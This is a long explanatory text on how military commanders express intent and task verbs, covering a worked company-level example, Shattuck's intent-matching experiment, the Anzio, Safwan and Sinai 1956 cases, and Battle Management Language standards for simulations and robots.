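Moving the tanks' crossing place meets at least the last two conditions. B Company can recommend the ford, but the brigade has to decide whether to send its tanks there. The company also needs approval to bypass the defenders of OAK if they exceed the bypass criteria. Leaving one platoon to fix them would take a third of the company, about the most the Army considers worthwhile.

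B Company can't ask the battalion for approval. The Army expects a subordinate who has lost contact to act within the intent, but it also requires approval for changes of this size. It doesn't give a formula for deciding between the two.

B Company should probably separate the actions that commit only itself from those that commit other units. It can leave one platoon at OAK and move the other two to the pylons, while an officer visits the northern battalion and a runner looks for the company's own battalion. If the northern battalion agrees, the two platoons can cross the boundary and hold the ford. This may go beyond the bypass criteria, but the company can reverse it if its own battalion objects. Redirecting a column of tanks would be much harder to undo, so the soldiers on the road should stop the tanks and explain the situation to the column's commander, who has the brigade's order and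 may have a working radio.

| Action | What B Company needs | What sets the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Keep firing at the defenders of OAK | No further approval | The task and the rules of engagement |
| Move two platoons up to the pylons | No further approval | The boundary |
| Fire machine guns across the boundary | A clearly identified enemy and no friendly troops in danger | The boundary and the rules of engagement |
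| Cross to the ford, or fire mortars near it | Coordination with the northern battalion | The boundary |
| Leave the defenders of OAK behind | The battalion's approval, unless they are within the bypass criteria | The bypass criteria |
| Send the tanks to the ford | The brigade's decision | The rule on changing a higher unit's plan |
| Shell a house that shelters only civilians | Nobody can approve it | The law of war |

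The verb "seizes" limits only the first of these actions, and the purpose doesn't rule out any of them. The purpose is why B Company wants to go to the ford. If its commander had only the task and purpose to go on, the company would already be walking past the pylons towards soldiers who weren't expecting it.

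## How well orders are understood in experiments and in battle

B Company's commander chose the ford assuming they had read the brigade's intent correctly. Researchers can test that kind of assumption in experiments. They give an officer an order, invent an event that disrupts the plan, and compare the officer's decision with what the officer who wrote the order wanted. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, did this with four battalions in the 1990s. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) is the fullest account of the experiment.

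### Four battalions and two surprises

All four battalions were on active duty. Two had tanks, one was mechanized infantry and one was ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, with maps, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The battalion staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had another week to write their orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew what Shattuck was studying, but the company commanders thought they were just helping the battalion practise writing orders.

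An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something stopped the companies from completing their task, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the second, they had completed the task with little trouble and had to decide what to do next. For B Company, the first report would say that the bridge had been destroyed, and the second that the company had taken it at 0430 without a fight. The researchers judged that the intent statements contained enough information to deal with both situations.

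The battalion commanders saw the reports first and described how they expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on video. Each battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether the responses matched their own. Former battalion commanders also watched, as neutral observers.

Sixteen company commanders with two surprises each made 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the responses as matches, or 53%. The researchers then rejected six of the 17:

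| Result | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Battalion commander saw a match, and the researchers agreed | 11 |
| The decisions matched, but only by coincidence | 3 |
| Battalion commander saw a match, but the decisions were substantially different | 3 |
| Battalion commander saw no match | 15 |

In the three coincidences, the company commander misread the situation and therefore stayed in place, which happened to be what the battalion commander wanted. In the three episodes with different decisions, the battalion commander had judged generously because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six matches, the rate falls to 11 in 32, or 34%.

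Both percentages are defensible. The 34% measures how often a company commander understood the intent and acted on it. The other percentage also counts the three coincidences, because a battalion commander in a real battle would have benefited from them, getting the wanted action in a total of 14 episodes. But those coincidences don't help predict what the same company commander will do next time.

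### What the successful officers did

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion's order, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring commanders before acting.

Most of the unsuccessful ones never mentioned the intent statement. Their problem was often not a wrong interpretation of the commander's words, since they didn't consult them. Shattuck and Woods also describe several other faults:

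- One officer decided to move his company to a new position when there was no time to get there. The enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way.
- A few put off any decision until they had more information.
- Some had received information about enemy units but left it out of their reasoning.
- Some stuck to their assigned task when a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield threatened the battalion's larger aim.

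Another cause, Shattuck found, was that some battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms such as "delay". If the battalion commander wants a delaying company to fall back slowly, but the company commander thinks it should hold its ground for as long as it can, they will expect the company to be in different places an hour later. Shattuck doesn't count these disagreements, so they may have spoiled only one or two episodes. But the officers belonged to the same battalion, where a shared definition ought to be easiest to achieve, and they had not discovered the difference during the two weeks of planning or the backbrief.

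Shattuck found no sign that company commanders did better when they had served longer under their battalion commanders. Their time together ranged from one week to 21 months. With only 16 officers, though, he would probably have detected only a strong effect.

In a 1987 study of nuclear power plant operators, Woods and two colleagues found that some kept following a rule after circumstances had changed, while others improvised without the knowledge they needed to succeed. The company commanders made both kinds of mistake. If an army warns its officers more sternly against one, it risks encouraging the other.

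### How much weight the 34% can bear

The sample was small, and its 32 episodes weren't independent, because each company commander answered twice and only four battalion commanders set the standard. The usual 95% confidence interval around the 34%, which assumes independence, would run from about 20% to 52%, but the real uncertainty is larger. One battalion commander who wrote unusually poor orders could have shifted the result a good deal.

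The study is also old. Shattuck finished the dissertation behind it in 1995, when the Army taught commanders to include a method in their intent as well as a purpose and an end state. The US Army has since changed its guidance on intent several times, and the experiment can't measure any improvement that followed.

A more basic problem is that Shattuck compared each company commander's decision with the one the battalion commander expected, though a different decision could have been just as good. If B Company's commander sent two platoons to the ford and the battalion commander would have sent all three, an examiner might record a mismatch even if the tanks would have got across either way. The researchers removed matches they thought were false but report no search for false mismatches among the other 15 episodes, so their correction could only lower the score.

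Every officer had an intent statement, so it isn't clear how much the intent helped. A group with only their tasks might have matched their commanders in 10% of the episodes or in 30%. The investigator also designed every episode to break the plan, so officers would presumably do better on an ordinary day, when carrying out the task as written is enough.

The test was easy in other ways. Nobody was tired or under fire, and the companies had a week to plan, whereas B Company had less than four hours. The exact percentage doesn't deserve much weight, but the experiment is decent evidence that a careful order, a written intent and a backbrief can still leave officers in the same battalion with different ideas of what to do.

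### What was wrong with the statements

The way the commanders wrote their intent may have contributed to the trouble. Shattuck and Woods found that the method was often so specific that it amounted to a single path from the start of the operation to the end state. Like Downes, they wanted the intent to leave subordinates free to find another way when something blocks that path.

Commanders also disagreed on how long an intent should be. Gary Klein, who studies how people make decisions, analysed 97 intent statements for a 1993 conference. They ranged from 21 words, about the length of B Company's mission statement, to 484, which a company commander would struggle to remember. Most had between 76 and 200 words. The word counts don't measure how well the statements worked, and even a short one can be useless.

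Shattuck gives an example from the National Training Center in California. A brigade commander who prided himself on clear intent statements wrote one of more than 200 words. It used several verbs that are now on the Army's list. One unit was to secure a hill and block the enemy to the west of it, while another was to fix an enemy force and destroy it, then seize defensible ground. In a later briefing, one of the battalion commanders asked him what his battalion's mission was. The brigade commander replied, with some frustration, that if the battalion got its job wrong, another task force would "not be able to get through".

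Shattuck thought this reply was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the written one. From it, the battalion commander could learn whose success depended on him, as B Company can from the words "in order to let the brigade's tanks cross". The written version was unclear because it contained so many tasks that a subordinate couldn't tell which mattered most, not because it misused "fix" or "secure".

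Observers from the Center for Army Lessons Learned found that some company commanders wrote overlong intents because they thought their own statement should mirror those of the battalion and brigade. These commanders included matters that no company could influence. A company's intent can nest within the battalion's without repeating it.

### Training officers to predict their commander

Shattuck proposed turning his experiment into a training exercise. The battalion's second in command would write three to five surprise reports and film the commander and each subordinate reasoning through them. Everyone would then watch the films together, and the second in command would look for differences in reasoning as well as in answers. This might expose both coincidental matches and disagreements over words.

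Researchers later tested a simpler exercise based on the same idea. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) distinguishes explicit intent, which a commander writes or says, from implicit intent, the expectations and limits left unsaid. Two commanders could issue the same statement even though only one would accept heavy losses for the bridge at OAK.

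The training tool was a folding card that fits in a uniform pocket. It prompts a leader to invent a situation and ask subordinates "what if" questions about it. Subordinates explain what they would do and why, and the leader explains whether their answers fit the intent. A leader can do this during a meal, without a computer.

The trial involved 166 soldiers in 49 teams. They filled in questionnaires before and after discussing one tactical and one social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes. About 70% said they had learned something about their leader's intent. Subordinates' answers also matched their leader's more closely after the discussion, and the increase was statistically significant. Team cohesion rose as well. Average ratings for satisfaction and usefulness were mildly positive, at about 3.7 out of 5.

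The trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The paper reports no control group, so the improvement may have come from an hour of conversation rather than from the card. Some of the teams were random groups with a leader chosen for the day, and a company that has served together for a year might gain less from an hour of getting to know each other. Orvis and colleagues also measured agreement straight after the discussion, and didn't test whether the teams would make the decision their leader wanted when faced with a new event.

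Part of the exercise had little to do with battle orders. The paper's sample scenario is about a soldier whose marriage is in trouble, and the leader's intent is "Mission first. People always." Discussing it could teach subordinates a lot about their leader's priorities, but it wouldn't show whether they understood a task verb such as "contain".

Experiments like these two seem to be rare. A Government of Canada book on command intent (2008) offers a possible reason. Its editors surveyed the science of command in 1994 and found researchers working almost exclusively on better information and communication systems. Histories of real battles can't give a success rate, but they add some evidence by showing what happened when a commander's words left room for disagreement.

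### Anzio: "advance on" the Alban Hills

At the end of 1943, the Allies were stalled in the mountains of southern Italy. They decided to land a force at Anzio, behind the German line and 35 miles south of Rome. The Alban Hills, about 20 miles inland from Anzio, lie between the two main highways that reach Rome from the south. An Allied force in the hills could cut the supply routes to the German army at the front.

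General Harold Alexander commanded the Allied ground forces in Italy. Under him, General Mark Clark commanded the US Fifth Army, and Major General John Lucas commanded VI Corps, which would make the landing. The official account, by Blumenson, in *General Lucas at Anzio*, sets out how the instructions changed between the three levels:

| Date | Source | What the Anzio force was to do |
|---|---|---|
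| 8 November 1943 | Alexander's instruction | Land south of Rome and head for the Alban Hills |
| 25 November 1943 | Clark's outline plan | Land a small force to help the main army capture the hills |
| 12 January 1944 | Alexander's instruction | "Cut the enemy's main communications" in the area of the hills and threaten the rear of a German corps |
| 12 January 1944 | Clark's order | "Seize and secure a beachhead in the vicinity of Anzio", then "Advance on Colli Laziali", the Italian name for the hills |

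Clark's November plan reversed the roles of the two forces. Alexander expected the troops from Anzio to capture the hills, while Clark gave that job to the main army. Nobody hurried to settle the difference because the landing looked likely to be postponed indefinitely, and it was still unsettled when the Allies revived the plan.

The word "on" in Clark's order could mean *to* the hills or only *towards* them. Blumenson says the vagueness was deliberate. Clark's staff expected a violent German reaction, as at Salerno the previous September, and didn't want to commit Lucas to a march inland in which he might lose his corps. Clark's operations officer, Donald Brann, took the order to Lucas in person and explained that the beachhead was the primary mission and all that the Fifth Army expected, but that Lucas was free to advance to the hills if conditions allowed.

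The evidence for this conversation calls for some caution, because Blumenson's footnote cites a passage that Lucas added to his diary later, and Lucas had an interest in showing that he had done what his superiors wanted. But the explanation fits Clark's earlier plan and the Fifth Army's preparations, which had shifted towards defence.

Lucas was already pessimistic. In his diary he compared himself to a lamb on its way to slaughter, and the operation to Gallipoli, the failed Allied landing of 1915. Cancelling a parachute drop ten miles inland also removed a strong reason to push forward, which was to reach the paratroopers.

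The corps landed on 22 January and met almost no resistance. Albert Kesselring, the German commander, had just sent his reserves from the Rome area to the main front. By mid-morning, the commander of the US 3rd Division had reached his first objectives and radioed that he was ready for further orders. Kesselring expected the Allies to advance on the Alban Hills and calculated that he couldn't stop a strong attack on 23 or 24 January. Lucas spent those days strengthening the beachhead, and by the 24th the Germans believed that the danger of a breakthrough had passed.

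The failure began with the operation's purpose, which had two parts. Alexander wanted to cut the German supply routes and threaten the German rear. A corps that stayed on the beach couldn't cut the routes, but it did threaten the rear, and Clark had argued in December that a force at Anzio would do so by its mere presence. Lucas could therefore think he was serving the operation's purpose. The two lines of Clark's order that Blumenson quotes don't give a reason for advancing on the hills, so Lucas couldn't use them to judge what he would lose by waiting.

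A defined verb would have removed the ambiguity. "Seize the Alban Hills" would have sent Lucas to the top, and "threaten the Alban Hills, but do not attack them without permission" would have kept him below. But Clark's staff knew how to write either order and chose to write neither. A rule against vague verbs would have helped mainly by making Clark and Alexander settle their disagreement before the landing.

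A clearer order might still have been worse. The Fifth Army's staff doubted that Lucas could reach the hills and also protect the port, without which he would have had no supplies. Blumenson treats both courses as valid. Clark wanted the choice to depend on the German reaction, and he could have written that condition into the order: "If the enemy has fewer than two divisions near the beachhead on the first evening, seize the hills in order to cut the highways." That would have been far more useful to Lucas than the word "on". It would also have required the planners to prepare for an unopposed landing, a possibility nobody had taken seriously.

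Lucas's superiors had a chance to clarify the order when the situation changed. Alexander and Clark both visited Anzio on the first day and seemed satisfied.

The two generals had a similar disagreement that spring over the breakout from Anzio. Alexander wanted the troops to drive through Cisterna to Valmontone. He explained this at several conferences but issued no direct written order. Clark, who offered no opinion at the conferences, knew what Alexander wanted but didn't consider himself bound by it. Shattuck's experiment measured whether officers could work out their commander's intent, but a subordinate can also understand that intent and prefer another plan.

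### Safwan: a place captured only on the map

At the end of the 1991 Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander of the US-led coalition, chose an airfield at Safwan in southern Iraq for the cease-fire talks. Jamieson (2015), in *The Victor*, describes it as little more than a strip of asphalt in the desert. Schwarzkopf thought the US VII Corps had seized it some hours earlier, and he wanted to hold the talks there to show that the coalition had won.

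No American troops had taken Safwan. Schwarzkopf was furious with the corps commander, Frederick Franks, and ordered him to take it at once. When American tanks arrived on the morning of 1 March, they found Iraqi tanks defending the airfield and the nearby village. Fighting had stopped on 28 February, and an American attack could have restarted the war at the site chosen for the talks to end it. The Americans gave the Iraqis an ultimatum and occupied the airfield in time for the talks.

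The important failure was in the reporting, which left Schwarzkopf mistaken about where his troops were when he chose the site. His purpose was clear, and so was the order to Franks once the mistake was discovered.

A false report of this kind can begin with a loose verb. Suppose B Company controls the bridge at OAK from the near bank but hasn't seized it. If a tired radio operator reports "We've got the bridge", the battalion may mark it as seized, and the brigade may send a fuel truck there. The same error can occur if a staff officer marks an objective as taken because the plan called for taking it by then. A defined verb would help in the first case if everyone used it strictly in reports as well as orders. It wouldn't help in the second, because the officer would be wrong about what had happened, however precisely the verb was defined.

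The safer remedy is to report facts that somebody can check. "2nd Platoon is on the bridge, both banks searched, no enemy in sight" is longer than "OAK seized", but it shows a headquarters which conditions the company has met. A headquarters could also ask which unit is at a site before choosing it for peace talks.

### Sinai: a target, a route and 48 hours

Moshe Dayan, chief of staff of the Israeli armed forces, commanded their 1956 attack on Egyptian forces in Sinai. Steven Pressfield's *Sinai 1956* (2011) places the campaign in the crisis that followed Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal and its blockade of the Israeli port of Eilat.

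The historian Martin van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), quotes Dayan on how he could give a unit its orders. He would point to the canal on a map and tell the commander, "There's your target and this is your axis of advance." The commander had 48 hours to get there. He was to keep signalling his progress, but not to ask for more men, weapons or vehicles, because there weren't any. Dayan was sketching his style, not quoting a particular order, and the written plan was more detailed. According to the military historian Hammel, paratroops would be in position to block an important Egyptian route, and a reserve brigade would seize ground around a road junction at Kusseima. Two larger forces would then wait for the government to decide which way they should cross Sinai.

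Hammel also writes that the advance stopped within ten miles of the canal. A brigade commander with only Dayan's sketch to follow would have driven on to the canal.

Dayan's orders left him with little influence over the fighting once it began. On one occasion, a whole brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later admitted that he had given his brigade commanders "a huge measure of independence", and that they had failed to coordinate their movements. He wrote that with so much improvisation and no strong control, the army's "capacity for misadventure" was limitless. His criticism carries some weight because it also applies to his own method of command. Time's *100 Hours*, a review of his campaign diary, reports that his frankness about the army's tactical errors enraged many Israelis.

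The loose orders weren't the only problem in 1956. The catalogue summary of Gawrych's *Key To The Sinai* attributes the difficult and costly battle for Abu Ageila partly to Israel's constricting alliance with Britain and France. In 1967, the Israelis fought for the same place again and won decisively, with effective command and control of their units. They seem to have learned to coordinate better, but they also had a much better plan, and Egyptian preparations had changed, so comparing the two battles doesn't isolate the effect of coordination.

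Poor coordination is still the most likely reason the third brigade stood watching. Its commander had a direction and a deadline, but no stated connection to the units beside him. Dayan's sketch has almost no task verbs, and adding "seize" wouldn't have been enough, because all three brigades could have had orders to seize something and still ignored each other.

Other verbs on today's US list, such as "follow and support" and "support by fire", would have helped more. Both tie one unit's task to another's, so either would have given the watching brigade a job in the battle in front of it. But somebody had to see the need for that job and assign it, and nobody can do that in an order written two days before a fight that starts in an unexpected place. The three brigades needed a commander close enough to see them all, with a working radio and the authority to tell the third one to join in.

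## Orders written for simulations, robots and language models

Two officers can argue about what "secure" means in an order, but a computer simulation must act on the word at once, based on a decision a programmer made months or years earlier.

Armies use battle simulations to train headquarters staff and compare plans. The staff write an order in their command system, the software that holds their maps, orders and reports, and the simulation then moves imaginary units to carry it out. Getting the order from one program to the other was the hard part. According to *Battle Management Language* (de Reus, de Krom and colleagues, 2008), almost every simulation had its own interface to command systems. Standard US military messages had many fields that a simulation could read, but the execution paragraph, which contains most of the plan, was free text.

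Engineers designed Battle Management Language, a family of formal languages, to close this gap. The first project began with the US Army around 2001. Its researchers went through more than 70 manuals, some for units as small as a platoon, and had a prototype for battalion orders by 2003.

### Verbs as codes

The researchers took their vocabulary from the manuals, but software couldn't use the definitions. An officer can learn a good deal from "possession of a designated area by using overwhelming force", but a program has no way to test whether force is overwhelming.

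Later versions of the language took their vocabulary from JC3IEDM, a data model that a group of nations maintained so that their command systems could exchange information. A data model lists the kinds of thing a system can store and how they relate to each other. *Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) Phase 1 Specification Development* (Blais, Diallo and colleagues, 2008) explains that each option in a fixed list in JC3IEDM has a short code, a display name and a definition. For example, the code FA has the display name "FACILITY" and a definition that begins with an object "built, installed or established to serve some particular purpose".

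A program can compare FA with the other codes on the list, but the definition is for the programmer. The task verbs are in the same kind of list, so a program can confirm that "seize" is a permitted verb without any information about what seizing involves. If someone swapped the definitions of "seize" and "secure" in the documentation, every existing program would run as before.

Each simulation's code therefore determines what a task verb means. One simulation might count the bridge at OAK as seized when B Company's symbol reaches it, and another when no enemy unit is within 200 metres of it. Both might fail to check whether the machine gun on the ridge can still hit the bridge. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009), in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, concede that the language cannot dictate how the receiving system carries out a plan. They advise analysts to judge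 the results by what that system did with the messages, not by what the sender intended.

The standard's rules for new vocabulary also favour words that several countries share. If a new term suits only one nation's doctrine, that nation can use it between its own systems but not in orders to another nation's systems. The rule doesn't prevent confusion over "secure", which several armies use in different senses, because all of them would send the same code.

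### The five Ws as fields

The designers split an order into the five Ws of a mission statement, and made each one a field or group of fields. The draft standard by Blais and colleagues uses them more broadly than an officer would:

- **Who** is any object that acts, or that somebody acts on. A bridge can be a "who".
- **What** is the action.
- **When** is the time of the action. The draft merges it with "what", because the data model stores times as properties of a task, and an order can leave it out.
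- **Where** is the location of an object or an action, which can be a point, an area or a series of places.
- **Why** is the reason for the action or the end state it should produce.

Some of these need further division before a program can use them. Tolk and colleagues point out that "where" might be the location of the unit or of its action. In "B Company seizes the bridge at OAK", the two are the same. But if C Company supports B Company by fire "at Hill 204", the hill could be C Company's position or its target. An officer would work out from the map which made sense, but a simulation needs a separate field for each.

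Software can check much of this structure. In the draft standard, a unit must have a name, an abbreviated name and a type. The receiving program first looks up the type and rejects the information if the type doesn't exist. It then looks up the unit's identifier and creates a new record if it finds none. These checks would catch an order with the unit's name misspelled as "B Compnay", or at least create a suspicious new record under that name.

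### A grammar with a rule for each verb

The five fields can be combined in ways that don't make sense. To rule these out, Ulrich Schade, a German linguist, and Michael Hieb, an American researcher, added the Command and Control Lexical Grammar. A formal grammar is a set of rules for building valid expressions. This one is "lexical" because the rule depends on the verb.

In the version that de Reus and colleagues describe, an order has this general form:

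> Verb, Tasker, Taskee, (Affected or Action), Where, Start-When, (End-When), Why, Label, (Modifiers)

The tasker is the unit giving the order, and the taskee is the unit that must carry it out. "Affected" is a person or thing the task acts on directly, such as the enemy in an ambush. "Action" is another task this one helps. The label is a unique name for the task, so other orders can refer to it. Modifiers cover anything else, such as the formation or how cautiously to move. Items in brackets are optional or apply only to some verbs.

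The grammar had 65 rules for orders, one for each verb. Four of them show how the requirements differ:

| Verb | What the task acts on | Type of place | End time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advance** | Nothing | A route | Optional |
| **Ambush** | A person or thing | A location | Optional |
| **Assist** | Another action | A location | Optional |
| **Rest** | Nothing | A location | Required |

An order to advance that gives no route is therefore invalid, like an English sentence without a verb, and so is an order to ambush that names no target. A program can reject either order before any simulated soldier moves.

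An example order from de Reus and colleagues reads "pursue BtlC CavB En towards Z at now in order to destroy En", followed by its label. In English, the unit BtlC orders CavB to pursue the enemy towards Z immediately, in order to destroy them. A program can parse the order because the items always come in the same sequence, and the place, time and reason begin with set keywords. It then puts each item into a labelled field for the simulation. The officer doesn't have to learn the notation, because the German team also built an editor with drop-down menus and a map where users click to select units and places.

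The rule for "rest" could be extended to other verbs, though the paper doesn't discuss this. US Army doctrine says that an order to secure or retain something must state for how long, but a staff officer can forget to include this. A grammar could make the end time compulsory for these verbs, as it already is for "rest", so that an order without one couldn't be sent. "Interdict" could likewise have a compulsory field for the effect on the enemy. These parts of the doctrine are easy to turn into rules because they concern what an order has to include, not what happens on the ground.

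It is less clear whether the grammar requires a purpose. The general rule doesn't put "Why" in brackets, which suggests that it is required. But *Harmonizing BML Approaches*, a set of slides by Schade, Kunde and colleagues (2009), gives an example with no "Why", in which a battalion orders Company A to block at a line called Tulip.

### The Objective OAK order in the grammar

Here is the OAK order in a simplified version of the notation. It assumes that "seize" follows the same pattern as "ambush", and the wording of the purpose is invented for the example.

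> seize Battalion B_Company Bridge_1 at OAK start at now end nlt 0600 in order to enable tanks_cross label_oak_1

"Nlt" stands for "not later than", and "tanks_cross" is the label of a separate order that sends the brigade's tanks over the river. Software with a map and a list of units could make these checks:

| Field | What a program can check | What it can't check from the order |
|---|---|---|
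| **Verb:** seize | It is on the list, and the other fields suit it | Whether both headquarters mean the same thing by it |
| **Tasker:** Battalion | It commands B Company | Whether the battalion commander approved the order |
| **Taskee:** B_Company | The unit exists and has no other task at that time | Whether it is strong enough |
| **Affected:** Bridge_1 | It exists in the database and lies within OAK | Whether it is still standing |
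| **Where:** OAK | The name is unique and has coordinates | Whether the task includes silencing the gun on the ridge |
| **When:** now until 0600 | The start comes before the end | Whether that is long enough |
| **Why:** enable tanks_cross | A task with that label exists and starts no earlier than 0600 | Whether taking the bridge will let the tanks cross |

A simulation could help with some of the right-hand column, for example by estimating whether B Company has enough strength and time. The estimate would be only as accurate as the simulation's assumptions about the enemy.

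The times are easy to get wrong when translating the order. The original gives one time, "not later than 0600", which is the deadline for having the bridge. The grammar requires a start time and makes the end time optional, so a clerk might put the deadline in the required field and write "start nlt 0600". That would let B Company begin its attack at the moment the tanks are supposed to cross. The translated order would pass every check on its own, so a program could detect the mistake only by comparing it with the tanks' order.

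Schade and colleagues acknowledge that the grammar refers to units and places by name alone, so communication fails unless each name is unique and defined in every system. If the battalion to the north also has an Objective OAK, the order could send B Company to the wrong one.

Because the purpose is linked to the tanks' order, if a report marks Bridge_1 as destroyed at 0440, the program can follow the label from B Company's task to tanks_cross and warn the brigade that the crossing is in doubt. With only the task, it could detect that B Company's objective was gone, but not identify who else to warn. Even with the link, the program can't work out that the tanks should try the ford instead. For that, it would need information about why the tanks were using the bridge, what else a tank can drive across, and whether the brigade would accept the delay.

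### Whether software needs the intent

Schade and Hieb tried to extend their grammar to the commander's intent. In the abstract of *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* (Hieb and Schade, 2007), they wrote that an order has to be unambiguous enough for software but expressive enough to convey the commander's goals. They argued that a formal grammar built on linguistic principles could do both, and that a data model such as JC3IEDM could not.

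A year later, the people drafting the international standard did the opposite and left the intent as free text. According to Blais and colleagues, they did so because machines don't need a purpose to carry out a task and can't make the independent decisions that the intent is meant to guide when communication fails. A statement of intent would therefore be useful only to human readers.

The first reason holds for a simulated platoon that drives where the program sends it, but not for a simulated company when the bridge it is attacking has just blown up. If the simulation has no purpose to work from, the company will keep attacking the destroyed bridge unless a person steps in. In a training exercise, that might mislead the staff about how good their plan was.

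The drafters did want to capture some of the purpose, so they divided "why" into two parts. The Global Why is the purpose or end state of a whole mission, and the Local Why is the intended result of a single task that can't be broken down further. Their example is a mission to occupy the city of Fallujah, capture al-Qaeda facilities and neutralize the group's operations. Planners split the mission into tasks and smaller tasks, each with its own intended result, and the software stores how they depend on each other.

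This lets a program use the purpose. The end state becomes a condition for stopping a task, and the connection between two tasks becomes a prerequisite for starting the second. At OAK, the simulation could stop B Company's task once the last tank was across, and keep the tanks from starting until friendly forces held the bridge.

But a stopping condition doesn't explain why a task is being done. The program can use "Stop when the last tank has crossed" to determine when B Company has finished. The condition would also be met if the tanks crossed 10 km away, and it includes no instruction for B Company to look for another crossing. The drafters say that expressing the "why" in a way that machines can fully understand "remains a challenge".

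*The Operations Intent and Effects Model* (2013) describes how intent, actions and effects relate in a command system, and says that software services need to interpret a shared intent as well as humans do.

### Three stages of a standard

The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization, or SISO, began work on an international version in 2004 and approved a group to write the standard in 2006. It is called Coalition Battle Management Language, or C-BML. The group planned three stages:

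1. **A data model**, to fix the vocabulary and the structure of the five Ws.
2. **A grammar**, to define which combinations are valid orders, and later which are valid reports.
3. **An ontology**, a formal description of the things in a battle and how they relate, so that software could check whether an order made military sense.

The stages roughly correspond to the kinds of error a program can catch. A data model lets it reject an unknown verb, and a grammar lets it reject an advance without a route. With an ontology, it could infer that a company occupying a hill must also control it, and flag an order that gave control of the same hill to someone else.

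The drafters openly discussed a drawback of the plan, which was that its first stage would give users a vocabulary but no rules for forming sentences. Some members thought the standard would be inadequate without at least a minimal grammar. The drafters replied that any grammar has to follow someone's doctrine, and that they had no mandate to choose one.

By 2009, there were two camps on how to design the language. One started from the data model, because a system can only interpret information that it has somewhere to store. The other started from doctrine and wanted the language to follow the way officers write orders. Schade and colleagues, who included people from both camps, show the conflict with a short order to block at a line called Tulip, starting no later than a given time. The grammar represents this order as a tree, with one branch each for the verb, the place and the time. The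 data model stores the verb and the time together and spreads the line over several tables, and the connections don't form a tree.

Both versions contain the same information, but someone has to write software to convert one into the other, and the conversion needs details that the grammar leaves out. The proposed compromise was to use the grammar for the structure of the order and the data model for the contents of each branch. An officer's phrase "at phase line Tulip" would stay together, and the data model would supply the full record of what Tulip is and where it is.

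SISO published C-BML as a standard in 2014. Its successor, C2SIM, followed in 2020 and combined C-BML with another SISO standard, the Military Scenario Definition Language, which describes a simulation's starting position, including the terrain, weather and forces. Combining them made sense because a simulation can't carry out an order to a unit that isn't in its scenario. C2SIM also uses an ontology, with a common core and extensions for particular kinds of operation, such as land warfare. It therefore reached the third stage of the old plan, but someone still has to choose numbers for how much damage destroys a battalion and how much fire is overwhelming.

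### The NATO trials

In 2006 NATO formed a research group, MSG-048, to find out whether a common language would work between countries. It gave its first demonstration at a simulation conference in Orlando in 2007, using eight software systems from five nations: three command systems, three simulations, the German order editor and a map viewer.

The scenario was a multinational brigade attacking an airfield near the Caspian Sea in a fictional 2025. A US battalion had to seize some bridges intact, and a Dutch or Norwegian battalion would then pass through it to take the airfield. The Dutch and Norwegian battalions each planned this second task, and the simulations were meant to help the brigade commander choose between them.

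The scenario has some of the problems of Objective OAK. The planners had to add "intact" to "seize" because the verb doesn't cover the state of the bridges. The paper also gives the brigade's task as to "secure" the airfield in one sentence and to "seize and defend" it in another, so even people developing an unambiguous language for orders used the verbs loosely when they wrote for each other.

Officers wrote the plans, and the team converted them with only minor changes. de Reus and colleagues report several difficulties, though:

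- The plans were flexible. They included backup tasks, such as being prepared to support another unit on order.
- Units could move from one commander to another during the operation.
- Control measures, such as lines that coordinate fire, could come into force or lapse partway through.
- An order couldn't start on a condition, such as the completion of another order.

The last of these would have been serious at OAK. The brigade wants its tanks to cross when B Company has the bridge, but the 2007 version of the language could only set a time for the crossing. If B Company took the bridge an hour late, the simulated tanks would still arrive at 0600 and drive into the fight. The team hoped to solve this by having the simulation send back reports, so that a person or a scheduling program could release the next order.

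The work in 2008 therefore focused partly on reports. A unit could report the start, progress or end of a task, using the same verbs as in orders. It could also report another unit's task, even if it could identify that unit only by its type or vehicles. Every report included its source, how reliable the source was and how certain the information was. Those fields might have prevented the mistake about Safwan, but only if somebody had filled them in honestly.

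Real reports are often vague, and the language has to represent that vagueness precisely. Tolk and colleagues give the example of "approximately 10 to 12 soldiers, likely hostile" near a bridgehead. A program needs to store the number of soldiers as a range, their hostility as likely and their location as approximate.

The 2008 scenario also had each battalion run its plan through a simulation, find the enemy too strong and ask for air support. The brigade would then task an air commander to support both battalions and decide how to divide the aircraft between them. This tested orders passing between headquarters as well as into simulations. A week-long experiment followed in November 2009 at George Mason University's campus in Manassas, Virginia, according to the university's *BML Papers and Presentations*.

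The 2007 demonstration is good evidence that different countries' systems can exchange an order and act on it. It wasn't designed to show that this improved anyone's planning. In 2008, de Reus and colleagues still listed the basic questions for experiments with military staff: whether the language would help commanders understand information better, receive less incorrect information, and issue a complete order faster. There was also no test of whether two simulations would respond to "seize" in the same way, the question that matters most for the meaning of the verbs.

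### Why a robot needs smaller tasks

Some members of the C-BML group wanted to postpone work on orders for robots because armies had just begun to use them. The drafters included robots anyway, arguing that the five Ws were general enough for orders to anyone or anything.

The same fields can need different levels of detail, depending on the recipient. Tolk and colleagues say that if the recipient can plan and has its own resources, the "what" can be a single word. They compare this with Auftragstaktik. A robot that can't plan may need every action broken down into tasks it can execute directly.

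For example, an engineer sergeant at OAK needs only "search the bridge for explosive charges". A simple ground robot might need something like this:

1. Drive to the near end of the bridge by a given route.
2. Stop at each support and point the camera underneath.
3. Send the images to the engineer.
4. Return by the same route if the radio signal drops.

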